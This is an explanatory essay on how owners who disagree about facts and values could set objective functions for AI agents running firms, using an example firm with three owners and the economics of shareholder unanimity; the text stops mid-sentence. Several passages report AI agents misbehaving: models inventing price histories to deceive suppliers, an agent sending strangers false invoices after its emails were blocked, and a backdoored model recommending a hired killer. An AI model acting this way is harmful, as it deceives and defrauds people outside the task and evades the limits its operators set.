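# Objective functions for AI-run organizations whose owners disagree about facts and values

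## The problem, and an example firm with three owners

An objective function is a rule that a decision-maker uses to rank its available plans and pick the best one. A delivery company might rank its plans by expected profit, and a clinic might rank its plans by how many patients it can treat within its budget. Computer scientists use the term more literally. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) describes an objective function as the mathematical specification of what a system should optimise or achieve.

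An AI agent is a program that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with little supervision. If an agent runs an organization, somebody has to give it a goal. That is simple enough when the organization has one owner with settled wishes, but most firms have several. Owners here are people with a share in the payoff and some claim to decide the goal, and they may disagree about what will happen and about what matters. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s in firms run by human managers and owned by shareholders.

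### Agency costs, and a problem that loyalty does not cure

Much of the economics of managers and shareholders concerns a different problem, that managers look after themselves. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), the standard account, defines an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more people (the principals) engage another (the agent) to do something for them and hand over some decisions. If everyone pursues their own interest, the agent will not always do what is best for the principals. For example, a manager may expand a firm because bigger firms pay their managers more.

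Principals can spend money on monitoring, which Jensen and Meckling define broadly to include budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules. Agents can spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing that they will not do certain harmful things, or that the principals will be compensated if they do. The agent's decisions usually still differ from those that would serve the principals best. The money value of that difference is the residual loss, and agency costs are the sum of monitoring spending, bonding spending and the residual loss. Jensen and Meckling find such costs in universities, unions and government bureaus, and even between themselves as co-authors.

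The residual loss measures how far the agent's decision is from the one that would be best for the principal. When several principals rank the plans differently, there is no single best decision to compare the agent's decision with. Replacing a self-serving manager with a perfectly loyal one would eliminate the agency costs, but the owners would still disagree.

Owners do disagree in practice. Li, Maug and Schwartz-Ziv, in *When Shareholders Disagree*, note that research on shareholder voting draws on agency theory and so focuses on shareholders who discipline entrenched managers. They think this leaves out something serious, because shareholders often disagree with each other too. They point out that many votes at shareholder meetings have a small minority on the losing side, even when the business looks routine.

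### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Ana owns 40% of the example firm, Ben 35% and Chloe 25%. An AI agent runs the firm and has to choose between two plans. Steady pays 100 whatever happens. Expand pays 200 if demand is high and 20 if it is low. The owners have discussed demand at length, and Ana still puts the chance of high demand at 0.7, Ben at 0.4 and Chloe at 0.3.

None of the three minds risk. In practice this means that each of them values a gamble at its average payoff, so that a sure 100 is worth exactly as much to them as an even chance of 200 or nothing. Real owners are rarely so relaxed, but the assumption keeps differences in nerve from getting mixed up with differences about demand. Ana's value for Expand is then

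0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 20 = 146,

and the same sum gives 92 for Ben and 74 for Chloe. These are values for the whole firm. Each owner receives only a fraction of the payoff, but the fraction is the same under both plans and does not change which plan an owner prefers. Ana wants Expand. Ben and Chloe want Steady.

Expand also harms the firm's neighbours, who have no contract with the firm and no say in the choice. Economists call this kind of side effect an externality. Ana would pay nothing to prevent the harm, Ben would pay 3 and Chloe 9.

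| Owner | Share | Chance of high demand | Value of Steady | Value of Expand | Would pay to prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 0.7 | 100 | 146 | 0 |
| Ben | 35% | 0.4 | 100 | 92 | 3 |
| Chloe | 25% | 0.3 | 100 | 74 | 9 |

### Facts, values and information

The fourth column of numbers (146, 92, 74) comes entirely from a disagreement about facts. All three owners want the firm to earn money, and if they agreed on the probability, they would rank the plans identically.

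The last column shows a disagreement about values, which can split the owners even when they agree about the facts. Suppose all three put the chance of high demand at 0.5. Expand is then worth 110 to the firm, 10 more than Steady. Ana's share of that gain is 4, Ben's is 3.5 and Chloe's is 2.5. Ana doesn't care about the harm to the neighbours, so she prefers Expand. Ben also prefers Expand, because his 3.5 is slightly more than the 3 he would pay to prevent the harm. Chloe would pay 9 to prevent it, so she prefers Steady.

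Chloe opposes Expand in both versions, so her vote alone does not show whether she doubts the market or cares about the harm to the neighbours. Good news about demand might change her mind if she only doubts the market, but if she cares about the neighbours, she might want the firm to reduce the harm first. Comparing a series of forecasts with outcomes gives some evidence of whose probabilities are better, though a single outcome gives very little, since an event with a 0.3 chance happens fairly often. No sales figure can show that Chloe was wrong to care about the neighbours. Until the harm comes up again, we assume that the owners care only about the money.

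Unequal information can look exactly like a disagreement about facts. Imagine that the owners had all started at even odds, and that each then came across one separate piece of evidence: Ana saw a full order book, say, while Ben and Chloe each heard of a customer cutting back. That could produce the same 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. But now a conversation would end the matter. In odds, the three pieces of evidence count 7 to 3, 2 to 3 and 3 to 7. If they are independent of one another, an owner who hears all of them multiplies the odds:

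7/3 × 2/3 × 3/7 = 2/3,

which is a probability of 0.4. Everyone would then value Expand at 92, and everyone, Ana included, would choose Steady.

In the example firm, the owners have already had that conversation. The table shows their probabilities afterwards, which still differ because they read the same evidence differently. Ana may think the last boom is the right comparison, while Chloe may think it is the last slump. Economists say such people have different prior beliefs, and neither of them need be irrational.

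There is some evidence that this residual disagreement exists in real firms. Thakor and Whited (2010), in *Shareholder-Manager Disagreement and Corporate Investment*, built a measure of disagreement between shareholders and managers and found that firms invest less where it is higher, even after controlling for Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Their measure was unrelated to the usual indicators of asymmetric information, where one side knows more than the other. This supports the distinction, but the measure is an indirect proxy and doesn't cover disagreement among shareholders, so the study doesn't establish how much of the disagreement among owners is of this kind.

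Talking also has limits as a way to resolve disagreement. *Public Information as a Source of Disagreement Among Shareholders*, by Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, studies shareholders who have the same preferences, and treats public announcements and shareholder meetings as things that can drive their beliefs apart. In the imagined case, Ana, Ben and Chloe came to agree because they pooled everything each of them privately knew, which a press release does not do.

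### From a manager's discretion to a stated goal

Suppose the three owners hire a human manager and ask her to run the firm well. She picks Steady. Ana thinks she is timid and Ben and Chloe think she is sensible, but nobody has had to say whose probability should count or how much profit the neighbours' comfort is worth. If Ana minds enough, she can sell her shares or try to have the manager replaced. Otherwise the firm carries on, and the manager uses her judgement on the next decision while the owners again grumble or approve. Her discretion lets the firm act without resolving the owners' disagreement.

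Jensen and Meckling would have seen little wrong with this. In their view, a firm is a legal fiction that serves as a meeting point for contracts among individuals with conflicting aims. It behaves like a market, whose outcome no single person intended. They call it "seriously misleading" to ask what the objective function of a firm should be, because the question treats the firm as a person, which people don't do with the wheat market.

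This is hard to fault as a description of firms under human managers, but an agent that acts on a stated goal needs the owners to state one. Even a bland goal, such as maximizing expected profit, doesn't avoid their disagreement. Expand has a higher expected profit than Steady when 200p + 20(1 − p) is more than 100, where p is the chance of high demand. This requires p to be above 4/9, or about 0.444. Ana's estimate is above that threshold and the other two owners' estimates are below it. If the instruction doesn't specify p, the agent will use its own forecast. It will expand at 0.45 but not at 0.44, so a difference of 0.01 in a forecast that none of the owners chose can decide between them.

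Today's agents take instructions in ordinary English, so owners can be as vague with an agent as they were with the manager, and their disagreement comes into the open only so far as somebody spells out the goal. But a vague goal leaves the agent without guidance on how to pursue it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) takes the case of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. This instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, whether and how often it must report back, and whether it can pass work on to other agents. With three owners instead of one user, there may be three sets of answers, and the agent will act even if it receives none of them.

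It is less clear whether AI agents also bring the old agency problem. LaCroix argues that an artificial agent, unlike a human one, has only the values people program into it, so no conflict of interest is built in. Hadfield and Koh (2025) give this some support in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They observe that most people dislike work, whereas designers may be able to give AI agents reward functions that rule out shirking. Much of the monitoring that human firms pay for would then be unnecessary.

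Hadfield and Koh also warn that although AI agents are optimizers, nobody can be sure what they are optimizing, because developers train them instead of writing out their goals line by line. They cite experiments in which language models behaved as if they had preferences that emerged in training, and other work that casts doubt on whether those preferences are stable. They also mention a model that researchers had trained to insert security flaws into code, and which then recommended a hired killer to a user with marital troubles. Results like these make LaCroix's claim that artificial agents have no inherent values seem too simple. Kolt warns that the familiar remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on agents whose decisions are hard to interpret and which act at great speed and scale.

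Loyalty is not guaranteed, but we can assume it for the sake of argument, because a loyal agent would still leave the owners' problem unsolved. LaCroix separates three sources of misalignment: a badly specified objective, unequal information between the system and its principals, and the plurality of those principals. A system can perform almost perfectly, hide nothing, and still serve one group of principals at the expense of another. From Ben's point of view, an agent that faithfully maximizes expected profit using Ana's probabilities would do this.

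### What AI agents could run at the end of 2026

AI agents make money in simulations. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by putting them in charge of businesses, has a benchmark in which a model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to earn as much as it can. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515 over six runs. All three models named in the title deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, made up price histories.

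Real customers have been harder to win. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real businesses that AI models thought up and ran, all of which lost between $18 and $503. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece, starting on November 30 and without human help. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business, mostly because it advertised heavily. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing, spent little and came first with an average loss of $89. The losses themselves are weak evidence, since many human founders would also have lost money after 77 hours. The ranking is more informative because it shows that doing almost nothing was the best plan available when profit was the only measure and the models had three days to earn it.

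In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent built on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000 and instructions to be profitable, to be friendly and easygoing, and to work out the details itself. The agent hired staff and secured a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Three days after Landymore's article, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). A café can have brisk trade while its budget shrinks, and some of the spending was on setting up, but Landymore's figures are the ones to use for judging profit.

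AI models also fall short at office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

The trial with the simplest goal had the worst results. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had no revenue, and most had spent more than half the time asleep. One, running on the model Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then switched to sending strangers invoices, totaling more than $12,000, for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Any owner would presumably have prohibited false invoices beforehand if anyone had realized the instruction needed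 to mention them.

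## Telling the agent to maximize market value

An agent told to maximize market value rather than expected profit doesn't need a probability of high demand, which the owners cannot agree on. A plan's market value is what its payoffs would sell for at current market prices. Under the right conditions, owners who disagree about demand all want the plan with the highest market value. Owners may also disagree about whose attitude to risk should count, but that conflict disappears if they have enough different things to trade. The dispute is therefore only partly a political problem, although *On the Scope of the Stockholder Unanimity Theorems* (Satterthwaite, 1981) observes that it looks like one that shareholders would have to fight out in proxy contests.

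### Why a pessimist can want Expand

Suppose people can trade two contracts. One pays 1 if demand is high, the other pays 1 if demand is low, and each pays nothing otherwise. Economists call these contracts state claims, and call markets complete when a claim on every relevant event is for sale. If the high-demand claim costs h and the low-demand claim costs l, a plan that pays H when demand is high and L when it is low has a market value of hH + lL.

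Now take an owner with a share s of the firm and other wealth w. By trading claims, this owner can arrange to have x if demand is high and y if it is low, for any x and y that satisfy

hx + ly ≤ w + s(hH + lL).

The firm's plan appears only inside the brackets, which contain its market value. A plan with a higher market value lets the owner afford everything a lower-valued plan would, and more. Beliefs and tastes affect which x and y the owner picks, but not what the owner can afford. Every owner who prefers more money to less therefore wants the plan with the highest market value. Economists call this result Fisher separation, after Irving Fisher, because it separates the firm's choice of plan from each owner's choice of what to do with the proceeds.

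In the example firm, suppose each claim costs 0.5. Steady is worth 100, and Expand is worth 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Ben's 35% of Expand would give him 70 if demand is high and 7 if it is low, which he likes less than the 35 he would get from Steady. But he can sell 31.5 high-demand claims and use the money to buy 31.5 low-demand claims, which leaves him with 38.5 whether demand is high or low.

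Ana and Chloe may prefer to bet on their opinions, and Expand lets them bet more:

| Owner | What the owner might trade for | Result under Steady | Result under Expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | As much as possible if demand is high | 80 | 88 |
| Ben | The same amount either way | 35 | 38.5 |
| Chloe | As much as possible if demand is low | 50 | 55 |

The price of 0.5 doesn't have to be a good forecast. Chloe thinks the high-demand claim is worth only 0.3, so she is glad to sell it for 0.5. If high-demand claims cost 0.4 and low-demand claims 0.6, Expand would be worth 92 and even Ana would want Steady, because her 40 from Steady would buy 100 high-demand claims, while her share of Expand would buy only 92. The agent still switches plans at 4/9, as it did when it was maximizing expected profit, but it now compares 4/9 with a price that anyone can look up and trade at.

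The owners do have to trade, though. If Ben keeps his 35% of Expand, he values it at 32.2 and wishes the agent had chosen Steady.

### Getting by with fewer markets

Investors can't buy a claim on every event that could affect a firm. *On the Theory of the Firm in an Economy with Incomplete Markets* (Ekern and Wilson, 1974) showed that owners can agree even when far fewer claims are traded, as long as the firm's decision doesn't change the set of returns available in the economy as a whole. The usual way to ensure this is spanning, which means an investor could copy the payoffs of any plan open to the firm by combining securities that already trade.

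For example, suppose that demand can be high, middling or low, and that only two securities trade. A bond costs 1 and always pays 1. A share in a rival firm also costs 1, and pays 2 if demand is high, 1 if it is middling and 0 if it is low. Markets are incomplete because there are fewer securities than levels of demand. But if Expand pays 200, 110 or 20, then 20 bonds and 90 rival shares pay the same at every level of demand. That portfolio costs 110, so Expand is worth 110.

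The proof depends on how people trade. An owner who thinks one more rival share is worth more than its price will keep buying until the next one is worth exactly its price to her. Ana will end up with more of them than Chloe, but once both have finished trading, they value one more share equally. The same is true of bonds. Since Expand is a bundle of bonds and rival shares, they must also agree on the value of a small move towards Expand. If the firm already has the plan with the highest market value, no owner can gain from a switch. *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025), a survey of fifty years of this work, gives the proof in a few lines. The proof assumes that people become more cautious as their bets grow, whereas Ana, who doesn't mind risk at all, would never stop buying.

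Spanning holds automatically when a firm's plans differ only in scale. If doubling the investment multiplies the payoff by the same factor in every event, the firm's share price is enough to value it at any size. Magill and Quinzii, in *Incomplete Markets*, trace this case to a 1967 model by Peter Diamond. Steady and Expand differ in more than scale, because Expand pays more than Steady in one event and less in another.

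Ekern and Wilson also found that owners agree if they care only about the average and variance of their returns. This doesn't help Ana, Ben and Chloe much, because the standard versions of the result assume that all investors assign the same probabilities to outcomes.

Ekern and Wilson's spanning theorem applies to owners who have finished trading and will keep their shares. Radner's reply, *A Note on Unanimity of Stockholders' Preferences among Alternative Production Plans* (1974), extended it to owners who have yet to trade, by treating the traded securities as if they were the goods in a model with complete markets. Zierhut and Hara think this extension rested on a loose analogy. It needs the further assumption that prices stay the same whichever plan the firm chooses.

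### Events that nobody can trade

If Expand pays 50 instead of 110 when demand is middling, no combination of bonds and rival shares will copy it. The prices of the two securities imply that claims on high and low demand must cost the same, say t each, and that a claim on middling demand must cost 1 − 2t. They don't tell us what t is. Expand is worth

200t + 50(1 − 2t) + 20t = 50 + 120t,

and t can be anything between 0 and 0.5. The market value of Expand could therefore be anywhere between 50 and 110, and Steady's 100 is inside that range. An agent with instructions to maximize market value would have to pick t itself, and the owners would be back to arguing about a forecast. Later economists proposed filling the gap with the owners' own valuations, weighted by shareholding.

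Gaps like this are normal. Magill and Quinzii attribute them to people's limited time and ability to work out contracts for every contingency, and to their willingness to break or dodge a contract when they benefit from it. Cheap computing has eased the first problem, and AI agents should ease it further. The second is harder to fix. Few people would sell the example firm a claim that pays out when its demand is low, because the agent that sets the firm's prices and advertising partly controls that demand.

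### A firm that moves prices

Fisher separation also fails when the firm is big enough to affect the prices of claims. In the two-event example, Expand's extra income in the high-demand event might lower the price of the high-demand claim from 0.5 to 0.4 and raise the price of the low-demand claim to 0.6. Expand would then be worth 92 and Steady still 100, so an agent that maximizes market value would choose Steady.

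Ana would object. Under Steady, her stake of 40 buys 80 high-demand claims at 0.5 each. Under Expand, her stake is worth only 36.8, but it buys 92 claims at 0.4 each. She gains more from the cheaper claims than she loses on her shares. The inequality above has h and l on both sides, so a plan that changes them also changes what the owner's money will buy. Zierhut and Hara say that much of the early literature overlooked this. They add that owners as a group can gain by moving prices in their favor at outsiders' expense, and that the owners may then all agree on a plan that does not maximize market value.

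*On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1977) gives a simpler example. A car monopolist can make only blue cars or only pink cars, and most buyers prefer blue. A shareholder who badly wants a pink car may vote for pink even if it costs the firm a lot of market value.

This kind of market power is different from the power of individual investors. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *Stockholder Unanimity in Making Production and Financial Decisions*, imagine a firm that owns the only well. Each customer buys too little water to affect the price, but the firm knows that the price will drop if it doubles its sales. Likewise, each owner may be too small to move the price of a share while the firm is large enough to move the price of the risks it sells. The theorem requires what Grossman and Stiglitz call competitivity, which means that if a firm's output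 rises by some percentage in every event, its value must rise by the same percentage.

Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, offered a way to derive this result instead of assuming it. If every firm is negligible compared with the economy, its shareholders will want it to maximize market value, even without spanning. Hart conceded that they may still disagree about which plan has the highest market value, because without spanning they have to guess some of the prices. Zierhut and Hara object that Hart's proof needs strong assumptions, such as that each set of plans leads to only one set of market prices. They conclude that owners who have not yet traded can't count on unanimity without spanning, however large the economy.

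I think the disagreement matters little for the example firm. Hart's owners would agree on the wording of the instruction, but an agent needs the missing prices to choose a plan.

### Owners who sell and owners who stay

Market value matters most to an owner who is about to sell. Grossman and Stiglitz make this precise by splitting the effect of a new plan on an owner into parts. If the owner has a share s₀ before trading and s₁ afterwards, the gain is

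(s₀ − s₁) × change in the firm's price + s₁ × owner's own value of the change in payoffs − s₀ × change in cost.

If spanning and competitivity hold, the change in payoffs is worth as much to the owner as the change in price. The formula reduces to s₀ times the change in price net of cost, so every owner wants the highest market value net of cost. Without those conditions, an owner who sells everything (s₁ = 0) still wants the highest net market value, but for an owner who keeps everything (s₁ = s₀), the price drops out of the formula.

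Suppose there are no state claims to trade, and the stock market would value the firm at 110 under Expand. If Ben plans to sell his 35% next month, he wants Expand, even though he thinks the firm would be worth only 92 under it, because somebody else will own the shares if demand turns out low. Chloe plans to keep her shares, so she wants Steady.

Grossman and Stiglitz think value maximization suits young firms, whose founders want to sell most of their shares and diversify. In a mature firm whose owners never trade, spanning is enough to make them agree, though not necessarily on maximizing market value. Most listed firms fall in between, because their owners buy and sell as news arrives. Owners then expect to gain or lose from price changes at different times, so spanning alone no longer makes them agree.

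Grossman and Stiglitz also doubted that firms maximize market value in practice. Their evidence was closed-end funds, which are companies that own shares in other companies and have their own share price. Almost all of them traded for much less than their holdings were worth. A manager could have raised a fund's value by selling the holdings and paying out the cash. Since managers didn't, Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that the shareholders didn't want it. That conclusion is poorly supported, because a manager who earns fees from running a fund has an obvious reason not to close it. Keeping the fund open for that reason would impose an agency cost of the kind Jensen and Meckling described, and would be weak evidence of what the shareholders wanted.

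The argument about takeovers is stronger. Many economists expected that if a firm failed to maximize its value, a raider would buy it, change its policy and take the gain. But shareholders who expect a raid to succeed will keep their shares and wait for the price to rise. If the raider offers them the full future value, the raid earns no profit.

### Harm to the neighbours

State claims don't address externalities. With both claims at 0.5, Chloe's share of the gain from Expand is still much less than she would pay to spare the neighbours, so she opposes it no matter how well she can hedge against low demand. No market prices the neighbours' comfort, so market value leaves out the harm to them. Owners who care about outsiders need a different objective, such as one they set by voting on values.

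### What the share price measures when investors disagree

A listed firm could tell its agent to maximize the share price, but that price may reflect only what the optimists think. According to *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (Bart and Masse, 1981), Edward Miller argued in 1977 that a share's price reflects the expectations of the most optimistic minority. Pessimists can push a price down only by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. If short selling is difficult or expensive, most pessimists stay out of the market.

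Suppose a third of the investors in a stock market share Ana's forecast, a third share Ben's and a third share Chloe's. The three groups value Expand at 146, 92 and 74, an average of 104. If nobody can sell short and Ana's group has enough money to buy every share, the price could reach 146. If Expand's payoff were 20 lower in both events, its average valuation would drop to 84, well below the 100 that everyone would pay for Steady. But Ana's group would still value Expand at 126, so the worse plan would still get the higher share price.

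The evidence for Miller's claim is mixed. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* reports significant overvaluation in shares that are both subject to wide disagreement and hard to sell short, but none where either condition is missing. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* reports higher returns on shares that analysts disagree about more, the opposite of what Miller predicted. Differences in how researchers measure disagreement may explain part of the conflict, since the second study's measure is designed to exclude the effects of uncertainty.

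*Do Stock Price Bubbles Influence Corporate Investment?* (Gilchrist, Himmelberg and Huberman, 2005) models how firms respond when their shares are overpriced. In the model, investors are right on average but disagree, nobody can sell short, and the manager knows what the firm is worth. The manager can sell new shares to the optimists, but each sale lowers the price, so the manager stops while the shares are still overpriced, much as a monopolist stops before the price falls to cost.

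In the main numerical example, the shares trade at about 1.4 times their true value and the firm sells about 14% of its equity. This cheap funding reduces the yearly return a new investment must earn, including an allowance for wear and tear, from 20% to 14.2%. If investors' demand for the shares is half as strong, the shares are just as overpriced, but the firm sells only 7% of its equity. The required return then falls only to 17%, so a large bubble can have a small effect on investment.

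Gilchrist and colleagues tested this on 22,522 yearly observations of American firms up to 2000, using the spread of analysts' profit forecasts to measure disagreement. When the spread rose unexpectedly, firms issued more shares and invested more, and their market value rose relative to the cost of replacing their assets. The effects were small, with changes in the spread explaining about 6% of the variation in share issues, 1.5% in relative market value and 1.4% in investment. These figures may understate the effect of disagreement, because analysts are better informed than most investors and probably disagree less. But the firms' sales relative to their capital also rose a little after the spread did, so firms may have invested more partly because their opportunities had improved.

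Thakor and Whited found that firms invest less when shareholders disagree with managers. This is compatible with the previous finding, although the two seem to conflict. Managers may hold back when shareholders doubt their plans, but when investors disagree with each other, managers can raise money from the keen ones.

### What an agent told to raise the share price would do

The manager in this model tries to serve the existing owners and cares about the share price only as a means to that end. An agent whose goal was the price itself would avoid issuing shares even when selling them to optimists would make the owners richer, because every new share lowers the price. It would also favour plans that investors disagree about, since more disagreement raises the price. If the agent writes the firm's announcements, it might even be able to increase the disagreement by making them vague, which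 would let optimists interpret them more favourably.

*Speculative Betas* (Hong and Sraer, 2016) argues that when investors disagree about the stock market as a whole, the shares that move most with the market become overpriced, again because of limits on short selling. An agent could therefore also push up the firm's share price by making the firm more sensitive to booms and slumps, whether or not that improved the business.

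*Information Aggregation, Investment, and Managerial Incentives* (Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski, 2011) models a manager whose reward depends partly on the share price. Investors are rational, but each has only a little private information, and the price combines it imperfectly. The price rises too far on good news and falls too far on bad news, so a manager who cares about it invests too much when the market is optimistic and too little when it is pessimistic. This raises the share price but lowers expected dividends, and the loss can become arbitrarily large when the price is a noisy enough signal.

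The manager in their model commits to an investment rule before trading starts, and investors take the rule into account when they decide what to pay. This assumption suits an AI agent with a published objective function fairly well, but it is less realistic for a human manager, who can have second thoughts. Nobody in the model lies to investors, but a real agent might, since agents in Andon Labs' simulation invented price histories for their suppliers.

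An agent told to maximize market value would take the prices of claims as given and use them to value each plan, whereas an agent told to raise the share price would treat that price as something to influence.

### Firms without a share price

Most small firms, including the café in Stockholm, have no share price. If spanning holds, the agent can value a plan from the prices of other securities instead. Magill and Quinzii calculate the value by finding the portfolio of traded securities with the same payoffs as the plan, then subtracting the investment the plan requires from the portfolio's cost. With three levels of demand and a middle payoff of 110, the agent could value Expand at 110 from the prices of bonds and a rival's shares, even if nobody had ever traded a share in the firm itself.

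The owners wouldn't need to sell their shares, either. Ben's 35% of Expand would pay him 70, 38.5 or 7. If he sold 31.5 of the rival's shares short and put the money into bonds, he would have 38.5 in every event, as he did with state claims. But if he can't sell short, he is left with a risk he dislikes, and the argument that he should want Expand fails for him. The agent could instead sell 90 of the rival's shares short on the firm's behalf, and Ana could buy rival shares if she wanted the risk back.

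Somebody also has to decide that 20 bonds and 90 rival shares are the right copy. That decision depends on a forecast of how the firm will do in each event, and the owners may disagree about the forecast as much as they did about demand. Traded securities can help copy the part of a café's takings that depends on things affecting every café, such as the price of coffee, but not the part that depends on whether people in one street like the place.

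Sometimes a range of values is enough. If Expand paid 260, 110 or 20, its market value would be between 110 and 140, depending on the missing price. The agent could choose Expand without knowing that price, because the whole range is above Steady's 100.

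## Weighting each owner's own valuation by shareholding

Where the market gives no price for part of a plan's payoff, the agent can use what that part is worth to the owners themselves. The economist Jacques Drèze proposed such a rule in 1974, and Hart and Grossman (1979), in *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies*, proposed a close relative, which economists usually call the Grossman–Hart criterion. Both rules pick the plan with the largest value of

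s₁V₁ + s₂V₂ + … + sₙVₙ,

where s₁ is the first owner's share of the firm and V₁ is her private valuation. This is what the whole plan would be worth to her, after costs, given her beliefs and her attitude to risk. To work it out, she needs a private price for income in each event, meaning the amount she would give up today for one more unit of it. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, who don't mind risk, the private price of income in an event is simply its probability.

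The rule matters only where market prices are missing, because owners who have finished trading already agree on the value of anything they can trade. One version of Expand in the previous section was worth 50 + 120t, where t was the missing price of a claim on high demand. If Ana values that claim at 0.45 and Ben and Chloe each value it at 0.40, the weighted average is 0.42, and Expand is worth 100.4, slightly more than Steady.

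*Production and financial decisions under uncertainty* (Bejan, 2008) gives an example of how badly maximizing market value can serve owners when markets are missing. Two people each own half of the only firm in an economy, and its shares are their only way to provide for the future. Each unit the firm invests lowers its market value, net of cost, by 2. Maximizing that value therefore means investing nothing, which leaves both owners with nothing to live on later. Both would prefer that the firm invest two thirds of a unit, though they disagree about what it should produce.

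### Side payments

The weights come from a test, which a plan passes if the shareholders cannot all make themselves better off by switching to another plan and compensating one another. Each owner gains or loses s times the change in V from a switch, so the winners can compensate the losers whenever the weighted sum rises. Zierhut and Hara call this standard group unanimity. They contrast it with a stricter one that requires the plan to be every owner's favourite, which no plan in the example firm meets.

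If the owners can't trade any claims, the sums are as follows:

| Owner | Share of Steady | Share of Expand, at own valuation | Change | Change after counting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 58.4 | +18.4 | +18.4 |
| Ben | 35 | 32.2 | −2.8 | −5.8 |
| Chloe | 25 | 18.5 | −6.5 | −15.5 |
| Total | 100 | 109.1 | +9.1 | −2.9 |

Considering only money, the agent chooses Expand. Ana can pay Ben 2.8 and Chloe 6.5 and still expect to be 9.1 better off. But if demand turns out low, her share of the payoff is 8, which is less than the 9.3 she has paid.

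In Drèze's theory, the payments are hypothetical. They test a plan, and once the firm has a plan that passes, nobody pays anything. But if the agent moves the firm from Steady to Expand without making Ana pay, Ben and Chloe are worse off.

The last column adds what the owners would pay to spare the neighbours. These amounts are personal, so they are not multiplied by shares. They lower the total from 109.1 to 97.1, and the agent chooses Steady. Ana would now need 21.3 to compensate the other two, which is more than she gains. The rule counts the neighbours' losses only as far as the owners mind them, which is one reason Zierhut and Hara insist that unanimity among shareholders is not a standard of welfare.

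Hara and Hens (2025) suggest in *Shareholder Engagement in an ESG-CAPM with Incomplete Markets* that such concerns make little difference overall. In their model, investors value income less in environmentally bad events, and the total welfare difference between Drèze's rule and market value is at most second-order, which means roughly that halving the strength of the concerns cuts the difference to a quarter. A single investor can gain more than this, but only at the expense of others. The result covers small departures from a case where the two rules agree, so it is weak evidence about a choice between two plans as different as Steady and Expand.

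### Shares before or after trading

Drèze's rule weights each owner's valuation by their shareholding after trading, while the Grossman–Hart rule uses their shareholding before trading. Suppose Ana needs cash and will sell half her stake to Chloe, leaving final shares of 20%, 35% and 45%. Weighted by the final shares, Expand is worth 94.7, and Drèze's rule selects Steady. Weighted by the initial shares, Expand is still worth 109.1, so the Grossman–Hart rule selects Expand.

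The case for weighting by initial shares depends on what owners believe about prices. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's formula, an owner gains from a higher price on the shares she sells and from higher payoffs on the shares she keeps. Hart and Grossman assume competitive price perceptions, meaning each owner expects the price to change by exactly as much as her own valuation does. She then expects to gain the same amount on each initial share whether she sells it or keeps it, so her initial share is the right weight.

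Under this assumption, Ana in the example expects Expand to raise the firm's price by 46, while Chloe, who is buying from her, expects it to lower the price by 26. Drèze, Lachiri and Minelli (2007) suggest calling such perceptions egocentric in *Shareholder-efficient production plans in a multi-period economy*. They imagine a terminally ill owner with no heirs. She may not value profits after her death, but it would be absurd for her to think the market doesn't value them either.

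Their alternative lets each owner have her own theory of prices, as long as it fits the prices she can already see. Each owner tells the firm what extra profit in each event is worth to her, including its effect on the price of any shares she plans to trade, and the firm adds up the answers. If Ana and Chloe agree on how the price would react, one gains on the sale exactly what the other loses, so the price effects cancel and the firm chooses Steady, as it would with final shares.

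Weighting by final shares also has a drawback. Bejan cites a proof that Drèze's rule, which uses final shares, may select the plan that gives the initial shareholders the smallest surplus.

In *Equilibrium Corporate Finance and Intermediation* (Bisin, Clementi and Gottardi, 2016), a firm values each plan at the highest private valuation of any investor, rather than an average, because that investor would buy the shares. All shareholders then support maximizing value. By this method, Expand would be worth 146, and Ben and Chloe would back it in order to sell to people like Ana. This requires plenty of such people with money to spend, and the basic model also rules out short selling. The method makes good sense when investors use the same probabilities but need to cover different risks, as in the model. When their forecasts differ, it values each plan using the most optimistic one.

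### False reports

The agent can't observe private valuations, so it has to ask for them, and the owners may lie. If the agent doesn't make Ana pay compensation, Chloe loses 6.5 from Expand. By reporting a value of 30 instead of 74, she lowers the sum to 98.1, and the agent chooses Steady. Any report below 37.6 would have the same result. If the agent does make Ana pay, Chloe gains more by reporting 40. The sum is then 100.6, so the agent still chooses Expand, but her claimed loss is 15 and she collects 8.5 more than she actually lost.

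Ana can exaggerate as well. Nobody can plausibly value Expand at more than 200 or less than 20, its best and worst payoffs. If all three owners go to the extremes, the sum is

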